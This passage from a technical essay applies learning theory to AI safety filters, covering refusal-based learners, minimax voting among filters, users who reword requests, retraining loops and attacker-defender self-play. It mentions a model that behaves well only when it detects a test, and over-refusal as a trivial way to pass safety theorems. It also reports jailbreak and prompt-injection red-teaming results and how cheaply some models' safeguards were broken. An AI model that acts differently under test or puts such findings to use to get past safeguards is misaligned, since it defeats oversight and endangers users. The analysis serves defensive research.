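α × total variation distance + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as 0.01, a 90% shift adds at most 0.009 to the expected loss per request. The second term shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Rejectron's bound does. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system could refuse more often for groups that are rare in its training data, and that developers might use refusals as an excuse not to collect better data.

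The assumption that one rule is right in both testing and deployment is probably a bigger problem. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of inputs in each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any learner and any amount of data, the refusal rate on test inputs and the rate of wrong answers on deployment inputs can add up to at least √(0.02/8), or 5%. Rejectron's guarantee is much weaker. Even with unlimited data, it allows wrong answers on 44% of deployment inputs and refusals of 80% of test inputs. The guarantees also fail if the correct answers change, for example because a new law redefines which content is illegal.

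### What a language model would need

Developers of a deployed language model often have plenty of unlabelled user requests, though privacy rules may limit their use. Searching for rivals is much harder. In principle, Rejectron would handle even a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The correct rule agrees with such a model on every test and disagrees with it wherever it misbehaves in deployment, so a complete search would keep finding rivals until the system accepted few of the requests on which the model misbehaves.

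Nobody can search all the rules that a large neural network could represent. If developers train only a few alternative models, they might miss one that would have disagreed with a wrong answer, and then the limit on wrong answers no longer holds. A complete search would probably make the system decline too many inputs, because so flexible a class probably contains a model that disagrees with almost any answer the labelled prompts don't settle. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, Rejectron's bound stays above 100% until the developers have more than 200 billion labelled prompts.

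Current systems therefore use simpler checks with weaker guarantees. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary instructions into formal logic and defers those that look unlike its reference examples. The system defers a familiar instruction with probability at most δ, but has no matching guarantee that it will catch an unfamiliar one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes language-model decision systems that answer only when a risk score is low enough. Its method is meant to limit the error rate among answered inputs as conditions change, and allows for a new batch of labelled examples after each change. Those labels avoid the main difficulty of PQ learning, but developers get them only after the system has already run under the new conditions.

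Open-ended answers also have no single correct label. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) instead describes an algorithm that compares the probabilities several models assign to a proposed output, and declines to answer if no output passes within a set number of attempts. Its guarantee is relative to the safest models in the group, so it depends on enough of the models being safe.

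The safety of declining an input depends on what happens to it next. *READY or Not* (2026) treats a business agent's choice between accepting a result and escalating it as a decision about when to decline, and evaluates the reliability of the agent and its human reviewers together. If a shift in the inputs sends reviewers 90% of cases when they expected 5%, they may start making mistakes too.

Agents face a further problem because they may have to stop halfway through a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert. The agent stops or hands over to the expert as soon as one of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with its training, would act differently. In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, handing over recovered 99.8% of the performance gap between the agent and the expert, and the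 agent stopped in only 2.4% of ordinary episodes. For a simulated walking robot with weakened motors, handing over recovered 51% of the gap.

Handing control to the expert did not always help. When the robot got a single shove at the start, its later positions looked familiar and handing over recovered none of the lost performance. In one version of the game Space Invaders, late handovers did worse than never handing over. The method also needs recordings of the expert working in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment. Its theory assumes the expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

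## Is a guarantee for every input distribution a worst-case guarantee?

A PAC guarantee is not a worst-case guarantee, even though it holds for every test distribution Q, including the worst one. The learner sees a sample from Q before it outputs a rule, so it can output a different rule for each Q. It will probably find a rule that is good on the Q it sampled, but no single rule has to be good on every Q.

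A single fixed rule whose failure rate stays below 100% on every distribution is much harder to get, because it must be right on every input. If it fails on even one input, its failure rate is 100% on the distribution that always produces that input.

Developers can sometimes close this gap by combining several rules, either by choosing among them at random or by taking a vote.

### Two filters and two attacks

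Suppose there are two attacks, and the developers have two filters that each block one of them. They can run only one filter on each request.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | Blocked | Gets through |
| Filter 2 | Gets through | Blocked |

If the developers always use the same filter, an attacker can succeed every time by sending the attack that filter misses. Yet for any known distribution of attacks, one of the filters fails at most half the time. For example, if 70% of the attacks are of type A, filter 1 blocks those and fails on the other 30%.

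The developers can get the same limit without knowing the distribution. If they toss a fair coin for each request to decide which filter handles it, either attack gets through half the time. They can't guarantee a lower rate, because an attacker who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two attacks gets through half the time against either filter.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' best guarantees always coincide in this way when each side has finitely many options. Let F be a mixture of rules, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing among them, and let P be a distribution over inputs. Then

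min over F of max over x of Pr(a rule drawn from F fails on x) = max over P of min over f of Pr(f fails on an input drawn from P).

On the left, the developers choose a mixture first, and the attacker then picks the worst input for it. The order is reversed on the right, where the attacker commits to a distribution and the developers then pick the best rule for it.

If a mixture of rules fails at most 25% of the time on each input, it also fails at most 25% of the time on average under any distribution P, so at least one rule in the mixture does too. By the theorem, the converse also holds. If for every distribution there is a rule that fails at most 25% of the time, then a single mixture fails at most 25% of the time on every input.

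*A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) uses a version of the minimax theorem that also covers some infinite games. It requires a bounded loss and a convex set of choices for each side, meaning that any weighted average of two choices is also a choice. The minimising side's set must be compact, and the loss must be convex and continuous in that side's choice and concave in the other's. Mixtures of finitely many rules satisfy these conditions because their expected failure rate is linear in the probabilities.

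Computer scientists often use the easy direction, known as *Yao's principle* after a 1977 paper by Andrew Yao, to prove limits on randomised methods. They look for a distribution of inputs on which every deterministic learner does badly. A randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its average performance on that distribution can't be better than the best of theirs, and it must do at least that badly on some input. In the two-filter game, each filter fails at least half the time against an even mixture of attacks, so no randomised choice of filter can guarantee a failure rate below half.

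### From weak rules to a vote that is always right

A filter that fails 25% of the time on every input is a poor filter, but developers who can run several filters on each request can take a majority vote. Suppose there are three attacks, A, B and C, and three filters that each miss a different one. An attacker can defeat any single filter every time by using the attack it misses, but a majority vote blocks all three attacks because two filters catch each one.

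The same thing works on a larger scale. Suppose that for every distribution over the 2^20 scores, some rule errs at most 25% of the time. By the minimax theorem, there is a mixture in which a randomly drawn rule is wrong on any given score with probability at most 25%. Draw k rules independently from this mixture. Their vote is wrong on a score only if at least half of them are wrong, which is 25 percentage points more than expected. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−2k(1/4)²) = e^(−k/8). The chance that the vote is wrong on any of the N scores is therefore at most

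N · e^(−k/8),

which is below 1 once k is greater than 8 ln N, or about 110.9. So some choice of 111 rules gives a vote that is right on all 1,048,576 scores. With 135 rules, at least 95% of random draws from the mixture would work.

The number of rules depends heavily on how much better than chance they are. If the best rule for some distributions errs 45% of the time, this argument needs 2,773 rules. At 50%, it gives no guarantee. In the two-filter game, for example, one filter votes to block and the other to allow whichever attack arrives, so the vote is tied.

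This proves that suitable rules exist but doesn't show how to find them. A method called *boosting* does find them, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire connected it to the minimax theorem in their 1996 paper *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. A simple version of boosting works as follows.

1. Give every input a weight of 1.
2. Find a rule whose errors carry at most a quarter of the total weight.
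3. Divide the weight of each input that the rule gets right by three.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and finally take a majority vote of all the rules.

Each round at least halves the total weight. If a quarter of the weight lies on errors, that quarter stays the same and the other three quarters shrink to one quarter, leaving half. After 93 rounds, the total weight is at most 2^20/2^93 = 2^(−73). If the vote were wrong on some input, at most 46 of the 93 rules would have been right on it, so that input alone would have a weight of at least 3^(−46). This is more than 2^(−73), so the vote is right on every input.

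### Why the last version doesn't inherit the guarantee

Boosting resembles patching, since developers who patch a system also give more weight to its failures and retrain it. But they usually release the latest version, while the boosting guarantee applies only to the combined vote of all the versions.

Suppose the developers start with the one of the three filters that misses attack A. They give A more weight, and retraining produces the filter that misses B. Another round produces the filter that misses C. The weights are then equal again, and the cycle can start over. Every patch fixes the most recent failure, but every release has a weakness that an attacker can exploit every time. If the developers had kept all three versions and let them vote, they would have had no failures after the third.

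Running 93 versions of a large model on each request would take a lot of compute, though running 93 versions of a small filter might be practical. The developers would also need correct labels for every input on which they want the vote to be correct. If they boost on a sample, the proof covers only the inputs in that sample, and they need a separate argument for the rest.

The assumption that every distribution has a fairly good rule is probably the biggest obstacle. If one attack defeats every version, no rule does well on a distribution made up only of that attack, and voting can't help. This seems to happen in practice. A vote of Redwood Research's four injury classifiers would probably have missed many of the examples that fooled the last one, because the classifiers shared most of their weaknesses.

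Voting can also reduce the number of patches. In the earlier example where each filter had to block exactly one score, developers might need about a million patches. A vote among three different filters from that class allows everything, because at most one of them blocks any given score. If the developers start with this vote, one patch is enough.

Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, prove that any class of Littlestone dimension d has a learner that uses only such votes and makes at most on the order of d mistakes. Each version of the learner is a majority vote of rules from the class, and the number of rules in each vote has a limit that depends only on the class, not on the number of inputs.

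### Sequences of inputs

The two-filter game lasts for one request. For a sequence of T requests, Abernethy and colleagues apply the minimax theorem to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first. Their result concerns regret, not the number of mistakes:

worst-case regret = max over joint distributions of E[sum of the lowest expected losses in each round − loss of the best rule in hindsight].

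A joint distribution gives the probability of every possible sequence of inputs. On the right, the adversary chooses this distribution and the learner knows it, so in each round the learner can pick the best rule given the inputs so far. On the left, the learner knows nothing about future inputs. The two sides are equal, so the best such learner does as well in the worst case as one that knows the worst joint distribution.

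The adversary doesn't gain from adapting to the learner's random choices either. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, prove that the adversary has an optimal strategy that fixes the joint distribution in advance and ignores the learner's answers. Their proof depends on measuring performance by regret.

These results don't turn a PAC guarantee into a worst-case one, because a joint distribution can make each input depend on the earlier ones. Abernethy and colleagues compare three kinds of adversary:

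- One draws every input independently from the same distribution.
- One draws inputs independently but can change the distribution from round to round.
- One can use any joint distribution.

Each adversary can do everything the previous one can, so the worst-case regret stays the same or increases with each adversary. A PAC guarantee covers only the first adversary, which is why thresholds on the continuum can have a PAC guarantee without a mistake bound.

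### Ten mistakes that no learner can avoid

The filter with 2^20 thresholds has a mistake bound of 20. A random path down its mistake tree shows how far randomising can lower that number. The opponent works down the tree as before, but now flips a fair coin to label each of the 20 requests. However the coin lands, some threshold still fits all the labels.

Even a learner that is given this whole procedure has to guess the result of a fair coin in each round, so it makes ten mistakes on average. By Yao's principle, for every learner, randomised or not, there is some fixed threshold and sequence of requests on which it makes at least ten mistakes in expectation.

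The requests in this example are far from independent, since each score depends on all the earlier coin tosses. If the opponent had to draw every score from one distribution, it could no longer aim each request at the middle of the remaining candidates.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, show that for every class, the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomised learner can guarantee is exactly half the largest average depth of any shattered tree. A tree's average depth is the expected length of a random walk from the top to a leaf. The ordinary Littlestone dimension uses the length of the shortest path instead of this average.

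This optimum is exactly ten for the filter. A random walk reaches any given endpoint at depth k with probability 2^(−k), so the average depth equals the entropy of the endpoint, which is at most log₂ of the number of endpoints. Each endpoint needs its own threshold, so there are at most 2^20 endpoints and the average depth is at most 20.

A learner can reach ten by blocking with a probability that depends on how the remaining thresholds split. If half of them would block the request, the learner blocks it with a probability of 50%. If three quarters would, it blocks with a probability of at least 79%. The learner is therefore more likely to make a mistake only when that mistake would eliminate many thresholds.

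Randomising matters more when no rule is perfect. Filmus and colleagues prove that if the best rule makes k mistakes and the class has Littlestone dimension d, the best randomised learner makes k plus an amount on the order of √(kd) + d. When k is large, an opponent can force roughly 2k mistakes on any deterministic learner. For example, if the class is thresholds and the best rule makes 10,000 mistakes, an opponent can force about 20,000 on a deterministic learner, while the best randomised learner makes 10,000 plus an amount on the order of a few hundred.

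Small random noise can also weaken the adversary. Rakhlin and colleagues show that linear rules, which have infinite Littlestone dimension, become learnable if such noise changes each input after the adversary has picked it. An adversary who bisects has to place each new input more precisely than the last, and the noise eventually makes that impossible. Developers can't rely on this in a text filter because attackers control exactly what they type.

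### Where the theorem fails or doesn't help

The minimax theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players each pick a whole number and the larger number wins. If one player commits to a probability distribution over numbers, the other can move second and pick a number large enough to win almost every time. So neither player can guarantee any positive chance of winning when moving first.

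A filter could face the same problem. Suppose each filter checks only the first m words of a request, where m varies by filter, and an attacker hides harmful text after n harmless words. For every distribution of n, some filter catches 99.9% of the attacks. But an attack with a large enough n gets through any given filter or mixture of filters almost every time. So there can be a good filter for every distribution even when no mixture guarantees any protection in the worst case. If requests have a maximum length, the problem disappears, since a filter that checks the whole request catches every attack.

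Hanneke and colleagues consider games in which each round has a winner and a loser and the rules have a finite VC dimension. They prove that the minimax theorem holds for such a game and all the smaller games within it unless the table of results contains an infinite triangle like that of the larger-number game. Classes with a finite Littlestone dimension never contain such a triangle because, as *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) describes, a class contains arbitrarily large sets of threshold-like rules exactly when its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

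Even when the theorem holds, a random choice protects the developers only if the attacker must choose an input before it is made. In each round of Rakhlin and colleagues' setup, the learner chooses its probabilities, the adversary picks an input, and only then does the learner draw its rule. If developers toss a coin once and release the filter it selects, an attacker who tries both attacks will get through by the second attempt and can then repeat the one that worked. Most releases are fixed in this way, so attackers can probe a single version for as long as they like.

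Tossing a new coin for each request prevents this, but an attacker who makes ten attempts still has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. A vote that is right on every input has neither weakness, even if the attacker knows every rule in it and can try as often as they like.

Regret can also be the wrong measure, because it compares the learner with a fixed rule on the inputs that actually arrived, and a different filter would have attracted different attacks. Bhatia and Sridharan (2020), in *Online learning with dynamics*, extend the minimax argument to cases where the learner's choices change the situation it faces next. They compare the learner with how each fixed policy would have done if used from the start. Their bound has an extra term for how much the learner's own changes affect its losses, and they show that such a term is sometimes unavoidable.

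### Training attackers and defenders against each other

Several research groups now treat red-teaming as a game and train both sides. One model writes attacks, another tries to respond safely, and reinforcement learning rewards each for beating the other. The groups hope the defender will become safe against every attack, not just those in a fixed dataset.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that the defender would answer every prompt safely at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and refusing always counts as safe. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score at −1. The defender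 could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be at equilibrium.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this guarantees safety only on average. It uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give is then safe.

Both theorems are less impressive than they sound, because a model that refuses everything also satisfies their conclusion. In both, "safe" means only that the reward model classifies a response as safe. Neither paper proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Wen and colleagues call computing their equilibrium exactly "generally intractable" for large language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender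 in turn.

When the developers and the attacker take turns adapting to each other, they can end up repeating the same moves. In the two-filter game, the developers deploy filter 1, the attacker switches to attack B, the developers switch to filter 2, and the attacker returns to attack A. In the long run, each filter is in use half the time, so the average of all the versions is the optimal mixture, but the latest version is never safer than the first.

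The results suggest that real training does better than this but falls well short of equilibrium. Liu and colleagues had a single model play both attacker and defender. For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 74% to 37%, while training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced it to 51%. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless answers to its own attacker almost 100% of the time. But X-Teaming, a method that plans attacks over several messages, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three trained models they tested. The near-perfect results on the training attacker's distribution therefore didn't carry over to a different one.

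*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains separate attacker and defender models whose rewards need not be exact opposites. This gives designers more freedom, but the minimax theorem no longer applies. An attacker rewarded this way isn't necessarily trained to find the defender's worst failure.

### Attackers that run out of variety

An attacker rewarded only for success has little reason to vary its attacks. Against filter 1, its best reply is to send attack B every time. Against an equal mixture of the two filters, both attacks work equally well, so it gains nothing by mixing them. Its reward therefore gives it no incentive to use the mixture of attacks that would teach the defender most.

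In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a common reinforcement learning method tended to make attacks less varied as the attacker and defender models trained together. They warn that this may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Two recent techniques meant to keep attacks varied didn't solve the problem.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause of the loss of variety in attacks. The measure of variety, taken from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compares how much the attacks written for the same request differ from one another before and after training. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacks retained 89% of their original variety when the defender was also learning, but only 50% when it stayed fixed. Updating the defender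 delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

The successful attacks were less varied than the full set, and new attacks worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often when they resembled earlier successes than when they resembled earlier failures. Rewarding only success would therefore push the attacker towards what had already worked. Tava ran each condition only once, so the percentages could easily change in another run.

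Liu and colleagues had a more encouraging result. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic, but when both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. They used a different training method, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Both sets of results suggest that a fixed defender makes the problem worse.

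*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker against many defenders at once to keep its attacks varied. The attacker specialises in *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. In early runs with one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight.

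Those differences between defenders are encouraging for voting, although voting works only if most defenders resist each attack. The group doesn't protect its members as a random choice of filter would, because the attacker can send test messages to the defender it faces before submitting an attack. Real attackers can often do the same, so this makes the group a better source of training examples.

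OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. To test whether the training generalised, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and one kind of task, agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The model also resisted all the attacks human contestants had written for that contest.

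This is strong evidence that patches based on a varied attacker can generalise. But the percentages measure performance against particular attackers, and the gap between 4% and nearly 50% shows how much the failure rate depends on which attacks the test includes. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and note that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

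## What do users who adapt to the system require?

Most of the guarantees so far ignore that users may change their requests because of the filter. A user whose request is blocked may reword it and try again, and a user who finds a wording that works may post it online. The guarantee the developers need after release depends on how users respond.

| Who sends the requests | Suitable guarantee | What it relies on |
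|---|---|---|
| Users whose habits stay the same | PAC guarantee or clean test run on real requests | Random samples from real use |
| Users whose habits change slowly | The same, with regular retesting | Small changes between tests |
| Users who adjust to the current filter | Mistake bound or PAC guarantee for strategic users | A rule that is still right after everyone has adjusted |
| Attackers who search for failures and share them | Mistake bound or, failing that, an estimate of what an attack costs | A perfect rule and lasting patches for the bound; limited budgets for the estimate |

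### Steady traffic and slow drift

If users' habits stay the same, the developers can label 3,000 random requests from real use and apply the rule of three. If habits change slowly, the result gradually goes out of date. Suppose the right threshold stays fixed and the discrepancy between one week's requests and the next is at most 0.01%. A filter that fails on 0.1% of requests today will then fail on at most 0.2% ten weeks from now. Measuring such a small discrepancy would take far more requests than the original test, so rerunning the test is usually easier.

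*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that jailbreaks also change over time, so a detector trained on one month of data and never updated eventually becomes ineffective. The paper proposes continuous self-training, in which the detector keeps learning from its own classifications, and a separate monitor for attacks unlike any seen before. Self-training was more accurate in the experiments, but it relies on new jailbreaks having something in common with old ones.

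A mistake bound covers any change in the requests, but it assumes that the right answers stay the same. If the right threshold moves, the developers can restart the bisection whenever no threshold fits all the failures since the last restart. This happens only if the right threshold has moved in that time, so if it moves k times, the filter makes at most 21k + 20 mistakes, or 230 for ten moves.

### Users who adjust their requests

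*Strategic classification* models people who change their inputs to get the answer they want. For example, a college applicant can retake a test to raise a score without becoming better qualified. In Shao and colleagues' version, the developers choose a rule, and each user then changes their input if a change within their reach would get it accepted, and otherwise leaves it alone. The rule fails if it accepts someone it should have rejected or rejects someone it should have accepted.

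Suppose every user of the threshold filter can reword a request to lower its risk score by up to 50,000 points without changing what they are asking for. Requests with an original score of 640,000 or more are harmful. With a threshold of 640,000, users can get harmful requests with original scores up to 689,999 through the filter by rewording them to score 639,999. A threshold of 590,000 separates harmful from harmless requests correctly, because a harmless request at 639,999 can be reworded to score 589,999 and pass, while a harmful one at 640,000 can only get down to 590,000 and is blocked.

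The ordinary mistake bound holds for any sequence of requests that some threshold classifies correctly as they arrive. It doesn't cover this sequence because, with the threshold at 640,000, harmless requests and reworded harmful ones both arrive with a score of 639,999, so no threshold separates them. The strategic model assumes instead that some rule classifies requests correctly after everyone has responded to that rule.

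With that assumption, the bisecting filter still makes at most 20 mistakes, but the developers have to patch it slightly differently. If a harmful request gets through, the right threshold must be below the current one. If a harmless request stays blocked, it must be above. Either way, the developers can discard at least half the remaining candidates. Unlike before, they must not infer anything more from a blocked request's score. At the starting threshold of 524,288, a harmless user with a score of 600,000 can't get through and so doesn't reword. The old method would conclude that the right threshold is above 600,000 and discard 590,000.

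The developers don't need to know how far anyone can lower a score, and the bound holds even if some users can lower theirs further than others. But a perfect threshold is less likely to exist when users differ in this way. Suppose an attacker can reword a harmful request to lower its score from 660,000 to 560,000, while an honest user has a harmless request that scores 630,000 and doesn't know how to reword it. No threshold can handle both correctly, because it would have to be at most 560,000 to block the attacker and above 630,000 to allow the honest user.

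### When the original request is hidden

Thresholds are an easy case because lowering the threshold makes acceptance harder for every user. With other hypothesis classes, a change that makes it harder for one user may make it easier for another. Shao and colleagues show that the mistake bound in such cases depends on what information the learner receives and when.

If the learner sees each user's original input before choosing a rule, it can rank the surviving rules by how far the user would have to move to be accepted, and use the middle one. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of the surviving rules, so the bound for N rules is log₂ N, as in ordinary halving. If the learner sees the original input only after choosing, the bound for some classes rises to N − 1, which is no better than trying the rules one by one.

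Their example works roughly like this. A system should accept exactly one of N request templates, and the developers don't know which. Some users are stuck with one template. Others start with a blank request, and some of these can put it into any template they like. An opponent who knows the current rule can always force a mistake:

- If the system accepts nothing, the opponent sends a user who could have used any template. The system wrongly turns this user away, but the developers learn nothing about which template is right.
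- If the system accepts blank requests, the opponent sends a user who can't fill one in. The system wrongly accepts the request, and again the developers learn nothing.
- If the system accepts a wrong template, the opponent sends a user who is stuck with it. This mistake eliminates only that template.

With 2^20 templates, the opponent can force 1,048,575 mistakes. If users couldn't alter their requests, one mistake would be enough to identify the correct rule, as with the earlier rules that each mark a single score.

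Choosing rules at random limits a learner's mistakes for a while. If the learner sees the original requests afterwards, it can keep its expected number of mistakes over T requests with N rules below √(4T log N). For a million requests and 2^20 rules, that is under 9,000, while an opponent could make a deterministic learner fail on every request. But over roughly N² requests, an opponent can force nearly N mistakes even on a randomised learner.

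PAC guarantees weaken less than worst-case mistake bounds when users adapt. If users are random draws and the learner sees their original inputs afterwards, the number of samples it needs grows like (log N)²/ε, ignoring the dependence on δ. To achieve this, the final system has to accept any input that at least one of two rules from the class accepts. A learner that must output a single rule from the class needs on the order of N/ε samples for some classes. A conservative learner that sees only the altered inputs also needs that many for some classes, up to logarithmic factors.

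The first drafts of users' requests may be much more useful for patching than the final versions. A chatbot's developers have some of these drafts, because many people reword a request only after the chatbot refuses it. They won't have the drafts of someone who starts with a jailbreak copied from a forum.

The better results also assume that each user can change the original input to any other within a certain distance of it. Shao and colleagues prove that without this assumption, both the number of mistakes and the number of samples can grow almost in proportion to N, even if the learner sees the original input first. Natural language may well be closer to the case without this assumption, since a few added words can sometimes change a model's answer completely while extensive rewording has no effect.

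### Retraining on inputs that the rule has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that includes strategic classification as a special case. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model represents such effects with a function D that maps each rule θ to the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using it. The *performative risk* of θ is its expected loss on D(θ).

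Developers usually respond to a change in inputs by retraining on recent data, which in this model means

θₜ₊₁ = the rule with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ).

A rule is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same rule. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has lower performative risk. A rule can be stable without being optimal, as the threshold filter shows.

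Suppose original scores are spread evenly, every user can again lower a score by up to 50,000 points, and the developers start with a threshold of 640,000. After each round, the developers choose the threshold that would have made the fewest errors on that round's requests.

1. In the first round, harmful requests with 50,000 different original scores pile up at 639,999, where there is only one harmless score. A threshold of 639,999 would have blocked them all, so the developers lower it by one point.
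2. Users adjust, and the pile moves to 639,998. It now includes one harmful score fewer and one harmless score more.
3. This continues until the threshold reaches 615,000. The pile then comes from 25,000 harmful scores and 25,001 harmless ones, so blocking it would cause more errors than allowing it. Retraining stops.

The filter still lets through half of the harmful scores it let through at the start, although a threshold of 590,000 would make no errors. The bisecting filter finds that threshold with at most 20 mistakes because its design assumes that a perfect rule exists, and it keeps adjusting its threshold until it stops making mistakes.

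Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable rule if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and D changes little enough when the rule changes slightly. Under these conditions, stable rules are also close to optimal ones. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle, as when the developers and the attacker kept switching in the two-filter game. The theorem doesn't cover the threshold filter, because its loss counts errors and so isn't strongly convex.

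They also give an example in which retraining does converge. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the rule predicts that an event has probability ½ + θX. The prediction changes the event's true probability to ½ + (μ + sθ)X. Retraining replaces θ with μ + sθ. With μ = 0.2 and s = 0.25, θ goes from 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and approaches μ/(1 − s), or about 0.267. But the performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2s) = 0.4, because a stronger prediction makes the event more predictable and retraining does not account for this effect.

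Even when retraining converges, users face an imperfect system until it does. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that developers fit each retrained model to the distribution its predecessor produced, so it is probably out of date when they release it.

The model also assumes that redeploying a rule produces the same distribution as before. This may be reasonable for loan applicants, but attackers remember what they have learned. If the developers withdraw a patch and restore last month's filter, attackers will use last month's jailbreaks against it from the first day.

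### What it costs to break a released model

Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set generally do much worse against attackers who can adapt to them. The effort an attack takes is therefore often the best available measure of a released model's defences. In July 2026 tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the other two models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cost less than $300 to break. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough to find one for cyberattacks alone.

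FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines components of known jailbreaks. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The cost is what an attacker would spend using this toolkit to find one universal attack. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expert testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It describes the results as "a floor" and cautions that they don't show the models are secure.

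All the weaknesses found involve known classes of attack, which other developers already defend against. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is therefore good evidence that developers can make attacks much more expensive with existing methods, but we can infer little from it about attacks that the toolkit can't assemble.

Another FAR.AI test shows that developers can leave even a well-known failure in place. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak published for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all the harmful requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

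Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the safeguards had failed to fix this known weakness, but they don't establish whether DeepSeek ever tried to patch it. Either way, a mistake bound would no longer apply, because it holds only if every failure permanently eliminates some rules. If a developer trains a successor without using the predecessor's failures, the mistake count restarts and can include the same failure again.

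DeepSeek also released the model's weights, so anyone can run a copy. The company can fix later versions, but it can't patch the copies people already have. A mistake bound is useless for those copies because they keep making the same mistake however often someone reports it.

### How far a patch reaches

A patch is more valuable if it also stops attacks that the developers haven't seen. The most discouraging evidence comes from software repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a defender patched vulnerable code, and an attacker read the patch and attacked again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. These rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. Reading the patches also gave the attacker an advantage that users of a hosted model lack.

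*P2Patch* (2026) checked repairs that had already blocked the attack that prompted them. Of these, 41, or about two in five, still left a way to exploit the same vulnerability. Later repairs were also open to attack, and the bypass rate didn't fall sharply after the first bypass, though the samples were small. If each patch had fixed most of the underlying problem, the rate should have fallen quickly.

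Patches aimed at the cause of a failure seem to do better. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes one patch for each family of attacks on AI agents, such as a check that someone has authorised a privileged action before the agent takes it. The patches, designed in advance, reduced the success rate of held-out attacks by an average of 36 percentage points across seven families. Attacks that used fictional framing or falsely claimed to come from a trusted source still succeeded about 33 points more often than those in the other five families. The held-out attacks didn't adapt to the patches, so the result shows that patches can generalise within a family but not how they would fare against someone trying to get around them.

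A patch can also make a system worse elsewhere. *PatchBench* (2026) collects verified cases in which a model gave harmful help, so that researchers can check whether a patch removes the failure and what else it changes. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes testing a quick patch on the original attack, on new variants of it, and on harmless requests. The harmless requests are needed because a patch that blocked everything would pass the other two tests.

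### Safeguards after release

To patch failures quickly, developers must find out about them. *Rapid Response* assumes that they can recognise a harmful answer after the system has sent it, but not in time to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company looks for such failures and what else it does to limit them.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before release, and outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI has also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

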